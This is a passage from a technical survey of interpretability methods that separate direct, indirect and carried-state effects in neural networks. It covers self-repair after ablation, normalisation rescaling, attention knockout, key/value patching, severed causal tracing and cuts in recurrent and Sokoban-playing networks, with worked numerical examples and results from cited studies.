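This shows that changing the readout is enough to correct the bias, but it is weaker evidence about where the model stores its knowledge of jargon. Keng and Sun conclude that fine-tuning left that knowledge in largely the same components, because ranking components by the accuracy of their direct contributions gave similar results in the two models. On the definition task, the direct contributions of lower-layer components had almost no accuracy. Those layers could still supply information that later layers need, and Keng and Sun acknowledge that direct attribution misses such indirect influence.

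Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, applied three methods to the same small two-layer transformer, which learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, inferring the rule from examples in the prompt. In models that saw both rules equally often throughout training and learned both well, mean ablation of the second attention layer lowered accuracy to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last. Direct attribution showed that the same layer contributed strongly to the correct logit in both tasks. Activation patching identified what the layer needs to receive, which the other two results do not show. In a run whose examples followed the other rule, restoring only the layer's key input was enough to recover both tasks.

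Other models were first trained mostly on copy-last examples. Ablating their second attention layer reduced copy-first accuracy to 2.06% but left copy-last accuracy at 99.1%, and direct attribution showed that copy-last relied mainly on the second MLP layer. Yet restoring the attention layer's key input still partly recovered copy-last. The key input can therefore influence this task even though the intact model can perform it without the layer's output.

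### Freezing or recomputing the final scale

The calculations above fix the scale of the final normalisation, but a real ablation changes it. If S₀ is the old scale and S₁ the new one, Rushing and Nanda show that removing a head with nothing downstream of it changes the logit by

Δlogit = (S₀/S₁ − 1) × clean logit + (S₀/S₁) × ΔDE

The first term rescales everything that was already in the stream. In the example, suppose that no later component responds but the scale shrinks so that S₀/S₁ is 1.02. Then

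Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

A 2% change in scale can therefore produce nearly all of the apparent repair. If the experimenter recomputes the scale in the readout-only cut, D and T are both 0.21, so there is no gap. Freezing the scale for D but not for the full ablation makes D 0.5, and 0.29 appears to have been restored. Rushing and Nanda use this second convention, so their measure of self-repair includes rescaling.

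Freezing the normalization scale is better for measuring what a component writes, because all contributions then add up exactly. Recomputing the scale shows what the model would output if that term were missing from the stream. The choice matters less for the difference between two similar logits. For example, a ratio of 1.02 adds only about 0.07 to the mean IOI logit difference of 3.56. Apart from bias terms, rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can change the model's confidence but not which token ranks first.

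Rushing and Nanda measured the effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so a head in the last layer has no component after it. They ablated one such head over a million tokens of ordinary text and examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, 98.75% when they replaced it with the mean, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. The output of a head that helps predict the right token tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

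Across several models, they estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because they capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, as uncapped percentages were too extreme to interpret. They note that it could partly mean that rescaling restores more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They recommend freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, because zero ablation changes the size of the stream most.

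### Direct and indirect effects of a successor head

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) contains an early comparison of all three effects. A successor head is an attention head that raises the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Gould and colleagues studied one in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens. For every token, they measured how much ablating the head increased the model's loss. They then grouped the cases where the loss rose according to what the head appeared to be doing: giving the successor of an earlier token, completing an acronym, giving a later item other than the immediate successor ("greater-than"), or copying.

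| Effect removed | Replacement | Successor | Acronym | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Mean | 38.2% | – | – | – |
| Direct | Resampled | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect | Mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Indirect | Resampled | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |
| Total | Mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total | Resampled | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |

Each percentage is a share of the total loss increase in its own row. The 33% means that a third of the loss increase from cutting the direct route occurred on successor prompts, not that the direct route carries 33% of the head's effect. The direct and indirect percentages should not add up to the total.

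Gould and colleagues take the low indirect shares as some evidence that downstream effects matter little for succession, but the shares alone can't establish this. If cutting the direct route added 1 unit of loss overall and cutting the indirect route added 6, then 33% of the first and 5.8% of the second would both be about a third of a unit. The total-effect shares are closer to the direct ones, which suggests that the direct route dominates, but only the underlying losses could confirm it. Using mean or resampled values made little difference in any row.

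The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of the direct cut. Its appendix defines the two procedures as above, but its main text applies the name "direct effect mean ablation" to inserting the mean during the run and restoring the clean output at the end, which is a state-only cut. The main text's 38.2% is close to the appendix's 33% for the direct effect and far from its 6.5% for the indirect effect, so Gould and colleagues probably ran a readout-only cut and described it incorrectly in the main text.

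### Later layers restore part of a lost output

McGrath and colleagues found that a full ablation did less damage than a readout-only cut in most layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. If later components depend on the ablated one, a full ablation should do at least as much damage. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the model's top answer. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output at the last position with values from 15 other prompts.

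In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer is ablated. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the recovery after ablations in earlier layers, and MLPs accounted for almost all of it after an ablation at layer 23.

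Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to keep backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B shows the effect but was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to separate the two changes. In both, a component writes 1 to the output and a later part adds its own term. In the erasure network, the later part writes the negative of the component's output. In the backup network, the later part writes 1 if the component's output is missing and nothing otherwise. The table extends their example to all four runs.

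| Network | Clean | Readout-only cut | State-only cut | Full ablation | T | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two networks have identical total, direct and indirect effects. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure the later part's contribution in the clean run, which is −1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

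Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the effect of ablation. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism.

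Much of the repair by the final MLP layer came from a few neurons that had been erasing the head's contribution. In Llama-7B, where the layer has 11,008 neurons, the most active of these on a given token restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But different neurons did this on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An experimenter therefore can't remove self-repair by freezing the same few neurons on every prompt.

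### Which heads restore the output in the IOI task

In GPT-2 small, two heads that lower the right answer's logit account for a large part of the repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of them, L10H7, a negative name mover in the IOI circuit. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war". The paper calls this copy suppression.

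Ablating the name movers in the IOI task made the model predict the right name less strongly, so L10H7 had less to suppress. Each downstream component's share of the repair is the rise in its direct contribution divided by the total rise. L10H7 and the other negative name mover, L11H10, together accounted for 39%.

The backup name movers respond differently. The name movers' output normally makes the backups attend less to the name, so when that output is missing, they attend more to the name and copy it.

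| Head group | Response when name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name | Change after the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers | More attention to the name | Lower its logit | Lower it less |
| Backup name movers | Less attention to the name | Raise its logit | Raise it more |

McDougall and colleagues also tested what signal the backup and negative heads respond to. They removed only the part of the name movers' output that lies along the correct name's unembedding direction, keeping the final scale frozen. This had little effect on most backup heads, so they must respond mainly to something else in the output. The direction mattered more to the negative heads, but they also responded to other parts of the output.

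L10H7 shows how a state-only cut can disturb a model. Most of the head's effect on the loss comes through its direct path to the output. McDougall and colleagues left that path intact and cut the head's paths through later components. L11H10 no longer received the signal that L10H7 had already suppressed the token, so it suppressed the token again. The loss increased roughly twice as much as when they left the link between the two heads intact. L11H10's extra suppression would have compensated for removing L10H7 in a full ablation, but here it duplicated suppression that L10H7 was still providing.

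### A standing response or a reaction to damage

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, disputes the view that self-repair has no single explanation. It proposes that the components that seem to repair an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model. Ablation removes the signal they oppose, so their opposition decreases. A partial ablation can distinguish this erasure network from a backup network. If the component's output falls from 1 to 0.5, the erasing part changes from −1 to −0.5, while a backup that switches on at any loss goes straight to 1.

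The study tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. The researchers set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between the activations on the two statements and Δ is the difference between them. The dose λ is 1 in the clean run, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when the core has the activation of the opposite statement. At each dose, they replaced the activation of a downstream unit with its value on the paired statement and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. This contribution followed a straight line:

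E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a "counterweight", which opposes the core's signal, and positive for a "relay", which passes it on. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. The unit then contributes −0.5 in the clean run, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1.5 after a full swap. An experimenter who compared only the clean run and the full swap would see the unit change from an opponent to a supporter and might conclude that a backup had switched on.

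Of the 81 downstream units that the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of a unit's response range. In the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

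The results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, but they don't show that all self-repair has one mechanism. Copy suppression, changes in attention, and a neuron that responds to its input could each produce a roughly straight line over a limited range. The researchers note that other smooth curves could fit the same doses. They chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be as high elsewhere. Besides IOI, they tested only one task, at one token position. A perfectly dormant backup of the kind that Gong and colleagues describe would also not respond measurably to small doses.

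The law covers only doses between −1 and 1, and many ordinary ablations fall outside this range. If a neuron's activation is 2.6 on one statement and 2.4 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of −25. The study found that the response levels off beyond −1, so a line fitted inside the range can't predict the effect of such an ablation.

It also attributes at most 4.5% of the change in the downstream units it checked to rescaling by the final normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. These percentages are shares of different quantities, and the interventions also differ. Removing a head's output shortens the residual stream, but exchanging the activations of two similar statements may not. Rescaling can therefore be minor in one experiment and substantial in the other.

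The design does not identify the internal routes involved. A unit's contribution is a total effect, so a counterweight may write against the verdict directly at the readout or change a later component that does. The core's signal may also reach the counterweight directly or through other units. The researchers found that slopes tended to be larger where the core's output weights aligned more closely with the unit's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This is consistent with a direct link, but the alignment predicted the unit's effect in the clean run about as well as it predicted the slopes. Removing the counterweight only from the readout at each dose would separate its direct contribution from its indirect effects.

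### Interpreting a gap between total and direct effects

With the final scale frozen in every run, a gap between the total effect T and the direct effect D means that at least one later component responded to the ablation in a way that reached the output. The sign of the gap gives the net direction of that response. In Chinchilla 7B, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers must have depended on them. In the middle layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, so the later response offset part of the direct effect.

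The gap does not show that the model has a mechanism for repairing damage. The erasure network produces the same gap as the backup network, and a change in scale can also produce it if the experimenter freezes the scale in only one of the two measurements. Rushing and Nanda add that some apparent self-repair may be an accidental response to the unnatural internal states that ablation can create. They also propose a less accidental explanation, in which several heads can do the same task and a later head does it if an earlier one has not. The backup name movers fit this explanation, since they copy names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. Induction and previous-token heads fit it less well, because they seem to have no backups.

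Nor does the absence of a gap rule out state paths, because the responses of different later components can cancel out.

To find out where a gap comes from, Rushing and Nanda split it into the changes in all later components' direct effects:

self-repair = Σ change in heads + Σ change in MLP layers + change from rescaling

Measuring how each component's direct contribution changes after an ablation shows which components carry the response to the output, but not how the effect reached them. Suppose that head A sends a signal to head B, and B sends one to MLP C, which writes the answer. Ablating A changes C's direct contribution even if C never reads A's output directly. Cutting only the link from A to C would leave the answer unchanged, while cutting the link from A to B would remove A's effect on it.

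## Cutting what later positions read through attention

A readout-only cut has an effect only at the position where the model makes its prediction. Components at earlier positions can affect that prediction only through the keys and values that later heads read. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows, and a transformer language model can store them as the state it carries forward for later tokens to use.

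Unlike a recurrent state, this state uses up a layer each time it passes to a later token. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that what one token computes in a layer reaches later tokens only in the next layer or above. A model that lists several objects would soon run out of layers if it updated a running record after each answer, so it has to work out its progress again at every token from the text it has already produced.

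### Attention knockout

Let q be a head's query at position r, and let k and v be its key and value at an earlier position c. The score, the attention weight and the head's result at r are

score(r, c) = q · k / √d

a(r, c) = softmax of score(r, c) over all positions c that r can read

o(r) = Σ a(r, c) v(c)

where d is the length of the key. To stop r from reading c, the experimenter sets score(r, c) to minus infinity, or to a very large negative number, before the softmax. The weight then becomes zero. The residual stream at c does not change, and all other positions still read its keys and values, whereas a full ablation at c would change them for every reader. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, named this method attention knockout. Mamba, which has no attention, needs an adapted version.

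Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer "Apple"). They blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens in every head, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

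They also measured how often the attention output at the last position favoured the model's answer over every other token in at least one layer. For GPT-2 XL, this happened in 68.2% of the prompts. The rate fell to 30.2% when they blocked that position from reading the subject, and to 44.4% when it could read only itself and the final subject token.

Geva and colleagues blocked attention in a window of several layers at once because the subject's information may already have reached the last position in an earlier layer. The window reduces this leakage but does not eliminate it. The information can also reach the last position through a third token, such as "owned", which the knockout does not block. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cautions that the measured effect depends on the prompt and the layer window.

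### The remaining weights grow

Attention weights add up to one, so removing one of them increases the rest. If the removed weight is a, every other weight is divided by 1 − a, as *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows in general form. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the weights and setting the value v to zero instead. The two edits change the head's result o by different amounts:

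masking the score: a / (1 − a) × (o − v)

zeroing the value: −a × v

Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 0, and the other tokens together contribute 1.6. Zeroing the value changes nothing. Masking the score multiplies the other contributions by five, which raises the result from 1.6 to 8. Language models often have a token roughly like this, called an attention sink, which receives much of the attention but has a small value.

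In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these edits in π₀.₅, a robot-control model whose beginning-of-sequence token receives a lot of attention and has a small value vector. For 15 starting states, they measured how far each edit moved the planned actions. They also counted how many of 250 simulated episodes succeeded.

| Edit to the token | Other attention weights | Median change in actions | Successes |
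|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | – | 107 |
| Score masked | Rescaled | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value set to zero | Unchanged | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value taken from another observation | Unchanged | 0.003 | 107 |

Zeroing the value changed the actions more than six times as much as masking the score. The numerical example had the opposite result, so an experimenter can't assume that either edit always has the smaller effect. Substituting the value from another observation made almost no difference, which means that the actions depend on a nearly constant signal, as the answers did in Yavuz's test of MLP neurons. The gain in successes is less certain, because a second run of the zeroing experiment on the same trained model gained 6 percentage points instead of 13.

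Knockout and zeroing the values both stop the value from getting through, but they disturb the rest of the head differently. Geva and colleagues nonetheless regard them as equivalent in effect.

### Masking the right bracket and a random one

Any knockout disturbs the computation, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) argues for controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compares the link between a cultural item and its associated identity with the link between the same item and an unassociated identity, and repeats the test 100 times on random heads.

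In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used a task where the right connection is known in advance. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. In the second layer, nearly all the attention from a closing position went to that bracket. Sharma and colleagues masked this single link and measured accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart.

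| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Attention to the right bracket | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, link masked | Guessing among the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 98.6% | 100.0% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 14 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 96.7 percentage points, to about the level of guessing. Masking a random link instead lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

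However, the random link is a weak control for the rescaling. It normally has almost no weight, so masking it barely changes the other weights, while masking a link with a weight of 0.986 multiplies the other weights by about 71. The control shows that the model doesn't break whenever a link is masked, but some of the damage could still come from amplifying irrelevant brackets.

A second experiment does not have this problem. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model closed it wrongly, then restored the clean state at the closing position. This had no effect before the second attention layer but fully recovered the answer after it. The full recovery was guaranteed, because nothing later in the model reads other positions. The lack of recovery before that layer is more informative because it shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached the closing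 position.

Some networks trained from other random seeds solved the task differently. One did the lookup in its first layer. In a similar task on subject–verb agreement, masking one link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks, but the fourth failed only when both layers were masked.

Sharma and colleagues also trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The probes could partly recover how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in the harder variants. Removing a two-dimensional distance subspace had no effect either, although removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model encodes these quantities but does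 not need them for its predictions.

One of their results limits this conclusion. Removing 8 to 32 probe dimensions from the queries and keys lowered attention to the right bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. They fitted the probes to the final block's output. If they also removed the directions there, as their description suggests, both attention layers had already run, so removing them could affect only the readout. The directions may therefore be unnecessary for the readout but still contribute to the attention that finds the bracket.

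### Patching keys and values

Key/value route patching changes the information that passes between two positions without deleting the route between them. The experimenter runs the model normally on a donor prompt and saves the keys and values at position c. In a run on the original prompt, the saved keys and values replace the originals only when position r reads c. All other positions still read the originals.

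A donor key changes how the head distributes its attention, and a donor value changes what the head copies. The two effects multiply because a token's contribution to the head's output is its attention weight times its value. Suppose the donor key raises a token's weight from 0.2 to 0.9, and the donor value raises its value from 1 to 5. The token's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.9 with the donor key alone, to 1 with the donor value alone, and to 4.5 with both.

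| Patched | Weight × value | Contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 | – |
| Key | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Value | 0.2 × 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The separate changes add up to only 1.5, so most of the joint change is an interaction. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that an experimenter can isolate the paths that run through values by freezing the attention weights.

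Gandikota and colleagues applied separate patches to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images as well as text. Each image was a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. In the original run, the question might be "What is the letter inside the star?" In the donor run, the image was different and the question was about another shape, such as a heart. The researchers patched heads at the shape word in the question and chose the images so that each kind of transferred information would lead to a different letter.

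| Taken from the donor run | Letter that the model gave, always from the original image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | The one in the heart panel | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads | The one where the donor image has its star | 83.1% |
| Both | The one where the donor image has its heart | 95.0% |
| Image values read by 16 heads | The one in the star panel, as before | 95.4% |

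The queries specify which shape to find, and the keys specify which panel contains it. Changing either makes the model select another panel. Changing the values had no effect here because these heads pick up only the panel's location, which is the same in both images.

Changing the values did redirect the model at a later step, in which another 16 heads carry the location from the shape word to the position where the answer begins. Giving these heads donor values, with their queries and keys unchanged, moved the answer to the donor's location in 87.5% of cases. The value one head copies can therefore determine where a later head attends. When Gandikota and colleagues instead blocked these 16 heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads in the same layers.

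The key can also matter more than the value in plain text. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) studies prompts in which a model must recall that B followed A earlier. Restoring the key at B's position recovered much more of the correct answer than restoring the value there, the query, or a key elsewhere. This agrees with the standard account of induction, in which the key encodes the previous token.

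### Decodable quantities that a route does not carry

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined knockout with route patching to test whether a network uses the quantities that can be decoded from it. They trained transformers with ten layers to extract one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a digit position D, counted from zero at the right. The answer is

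⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255 and B = 16, the answer is 15 for D = 0, 15 for D = 1 and 0 for D = 2. Three networks with different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on numbers and bases that had not occurred together in training.

The formula suggests an algorithm: calculate Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes to predict each quantity from the residual stream. A probe's R² is 1 if it predicts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

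| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ, before and after rounding | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results fit the staged algorithm, but the intermediate quantities could already be decoded fairly well from untrained networks. For the two quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's R² and 1. Good decoding can therefore come partly from the architecture and the prompt's layout.

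Darade and Thorat then blocked the positions that output the answer's two digits from attending to the position of D. They set the attention scores for those connections to −10⁹ and left all other scores unchanged.

| Layers where the link was masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All (0–9) | 32.06% |

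Layer 1 matters most, since adding it to a mask of layers 2 to 9 lowers accuracy by another 56 points. Later layers can partly make up for its loss, because accuracy is still 73% when only layers 0 and 1 are masked. This dependence on early layers is some evidence against the staged algorithm, but not enough to reject it, because the quotients were already easy to decode in early layers.

Donor patches tested what the link carries by replacing the keys and values that the output positions read from D's position with those from a donor run. The residual stream at D's position stayed the same. Each donor prompt differed from the original in one input and had a different answer.

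| Input that differed in the donor | Layers patched | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 25.11% | 67.63% |
| N | All | 100% | 0% |
| B | All | 100% | 0% |
| D | All | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient N / Bᴰ depends on all three inputs, so if the output positions obtained it through this route, a donor with a different N or B would have changed the answer. Only a donor with a different D changed it. Patching layer 1 alone had a less complete effect that varied between networks, with the donor's answer appearing in 81%, 79% and 43% of cases.

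Cutting one route may have no effect if the same quantity also arrives by another. Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention links that could do the task with all other links masked. The resulting circuits kept about 28% of the possible links between positions and reached 93.4% accuracy. In all three networks, N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes, and the search found no consistent link that combined them earlier. This makes a hidden route for the quotient less likely, although a greedy search can miss redundant routes and the circuits lost six points of accuracy.

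A linear probe can therefore recover the quotient from the position of D, but the output positions use only the information about D. Darade and Thorat do not conclude that the network never calculates the quotient, because they did not analyze the computation at the output positions, which may still do the same arithmetic once the three inputs arrive.

### Severed causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had earlier restricted routes at a single position. Their main method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", which lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer ("Seattle") by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the clean state at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points.

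In the severed variant, Meng and colleagues restored the clean state at a token but froze that token's MLP outputs at their values from the noisy run. The restored state could then affect the answer only through paths that avoid those MLP layers. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention layers made no comparable difference. They described the experiment as a probe of path-specific effects and concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the last position.

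*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J with a similar result. Restoring the earliest attention layers had a strong effect in that model, but only severing the MLPs left a large gap. Geva and colleagues found more support in GPT-2 XL, where zeroing early MLP layers at the last subject token removed about 88% of the subject-related words they could decode there, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

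*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) concludes that severing does not suppress attention enough, because information can take other paths around a frozen attention layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention layers had a large effect, but severing the most important attention layer reduced the restored effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer. Zeroing the output of several early attention layers at once made the model produce far fewer words related to the subject.

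The results may also disagree because restoring the state at one token leaves noise in the keys and values of the other subject tokens. Attention at the restored token still reads those, so its output may remain largely corrupted whether or not the experimenter freezes it. Severing attention would then have little effect even if the intact model relied on it. Choe and colleagues' zeroing test also removed five layers and used a different measure of success, so it does not directly check the severed result. The severed test is good evidence that a restored state acts through later MLP layers, but weak evidence that attention is unimportant.

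Even a reliable localisation may not show where to edit a fact. Geva and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) for the finding that editing weights outside the layers where tracing located a fact can also change that fact.

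## Separating output from carried state in recurrent, looped and multi-stream networks

Attention keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, so an experimenter can hide one token from one later position without intervening on anything else. A recurrent network instead combines all the tokens it has processed into one fixed-size state. That state is used both to compute the current output and to start the next step, so separating the two roles requires intervening inside the recurrent block.

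### Where to cut a recurrent block

Let xₜ be the block's input at step t, hₜ its state and yₜ its output:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ, xₜ)

The state hₜ has two readers: g at the same step and f at the next one. The input xₜ also has two, f and g at the same step. An experimenter can cut each of these links separately. Suppose that f halves the old state and adds the input, while g doubles the state and adds the input:

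hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

yₜ = 2hₜ + xₜ

With h₀ = 2, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the states are h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3. The table shows the outputs after different cuts.

| Set to zero | For which reader | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 11 | 7 |
| h₁ | g at step 1 (readout-only cut) | 3 | 7 |
| h₁ | f at step 2 (state-only cut) | 11 | 3 |
| h₁ | Both (full ablation) | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ | g at step 1 | 8 | 7 |
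| x₁ | f at step 1 | 5 | 4 |
| h₀ | f at step 1 | 9 | 6 |

The readout-only cut degrades only the current step. The state-only cut leaves the current step intact and degrades the next one, with a weaker effect on later steps. Because this network is linear, the two losses add up exactly to the loss from full ablation, and the interaction term in the four-run decomposition is zero. Cutting an input to f affects both steps because the altered h₁ feeds both the readout and the next state update. Removing x₁ from the state update deletes the new information at step 1, and removing h₀ deletes the information carried over from earlier steps.

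The separation between steps fails if the output can reach later steps by a route other than the carried state. When a language model writes text, each generated token becomes input to the next step. In a game, the chosen move changes the next observation. In a stack of recurrent blocks, y₁ enters the block above, which has its own state. To measure the effect of a readout-only cut in such a system, an experimenter has to replay the inputs from the clean run and specify which block's state counts as the carried state.

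The effect of a cut also depends on how long afterwards the output is measured. In the example, a single state-only cut lowers the output by 4 at step 2, by 2 at step 3 and by 1 at step 4. An experimenter who measured only the last step of a long run could conclude that the network does not use its memory, although repeating the cut at every step would show that it does.

### Clearing stored plans in the Sokoban network

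Taufeeque and colleagues cut the memory of single hidden dimensions in their Sokoban network. They examined all 96 dimensions by hand and labelled 59 as "path channels". A path channel is active on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a certain direction. The other 37 hold mostly short-term information, such as the next move or the positions of the targets.

To clear a channel's memory, the researchers set its previous value to zero and recomputed the channel from a single observation and the intact channels. This resembles removing h₀ in the table above, but for only part of the state. The channel loses only what it had accumulated over earlier steps. It still receives a plausible value, so the network stays closer to its training conditions than if the channel remained at zero.

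| Channels cleared | Fall in the share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% (± 2.8) |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% (± 2.4) |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% (± 1.9) |

Clearing the path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing a random subset of 37 channels. Both sets were the same size, so the number of channels cleared does not explain the difference.

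Eight of the non-path channels represent the next move, and they show that a unit can control the output without storing anything for long. When Taufeeque and colleagues changed these channels to indicate another direction, the agent followed in about 99% of the 10,000 transitions they examined. Yet clearing the memory of the whole non-path group reduced performance only slightly, because the network can recompute the next move at each step. Plans depend more on storage. For example, if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second box's direction until the first box has passed.

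The experiment separates memory from fresh computation, but it does not separate the present output from the carried state, because the recomputed channel feeds both the present decision and the next step. The network may therefore solve fewer puzzles because it chooses a move without the plan, because it fails to pass the plan on, or both.

The researchers also cut a link within the state update. They built a level with two equally good routes for a box, one starting downwards and one to the right. In the intact network, the slightly stronger plan suppressed the other within two steps. When they zeroed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both plans stayed active. This intervention removes one channel's influence on another while preserving each channel's own memory.

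### Two routes into a Mamba state

Mamba is a state space model whose state update is linear in the state. In simplified form, it computes

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Dxₜ

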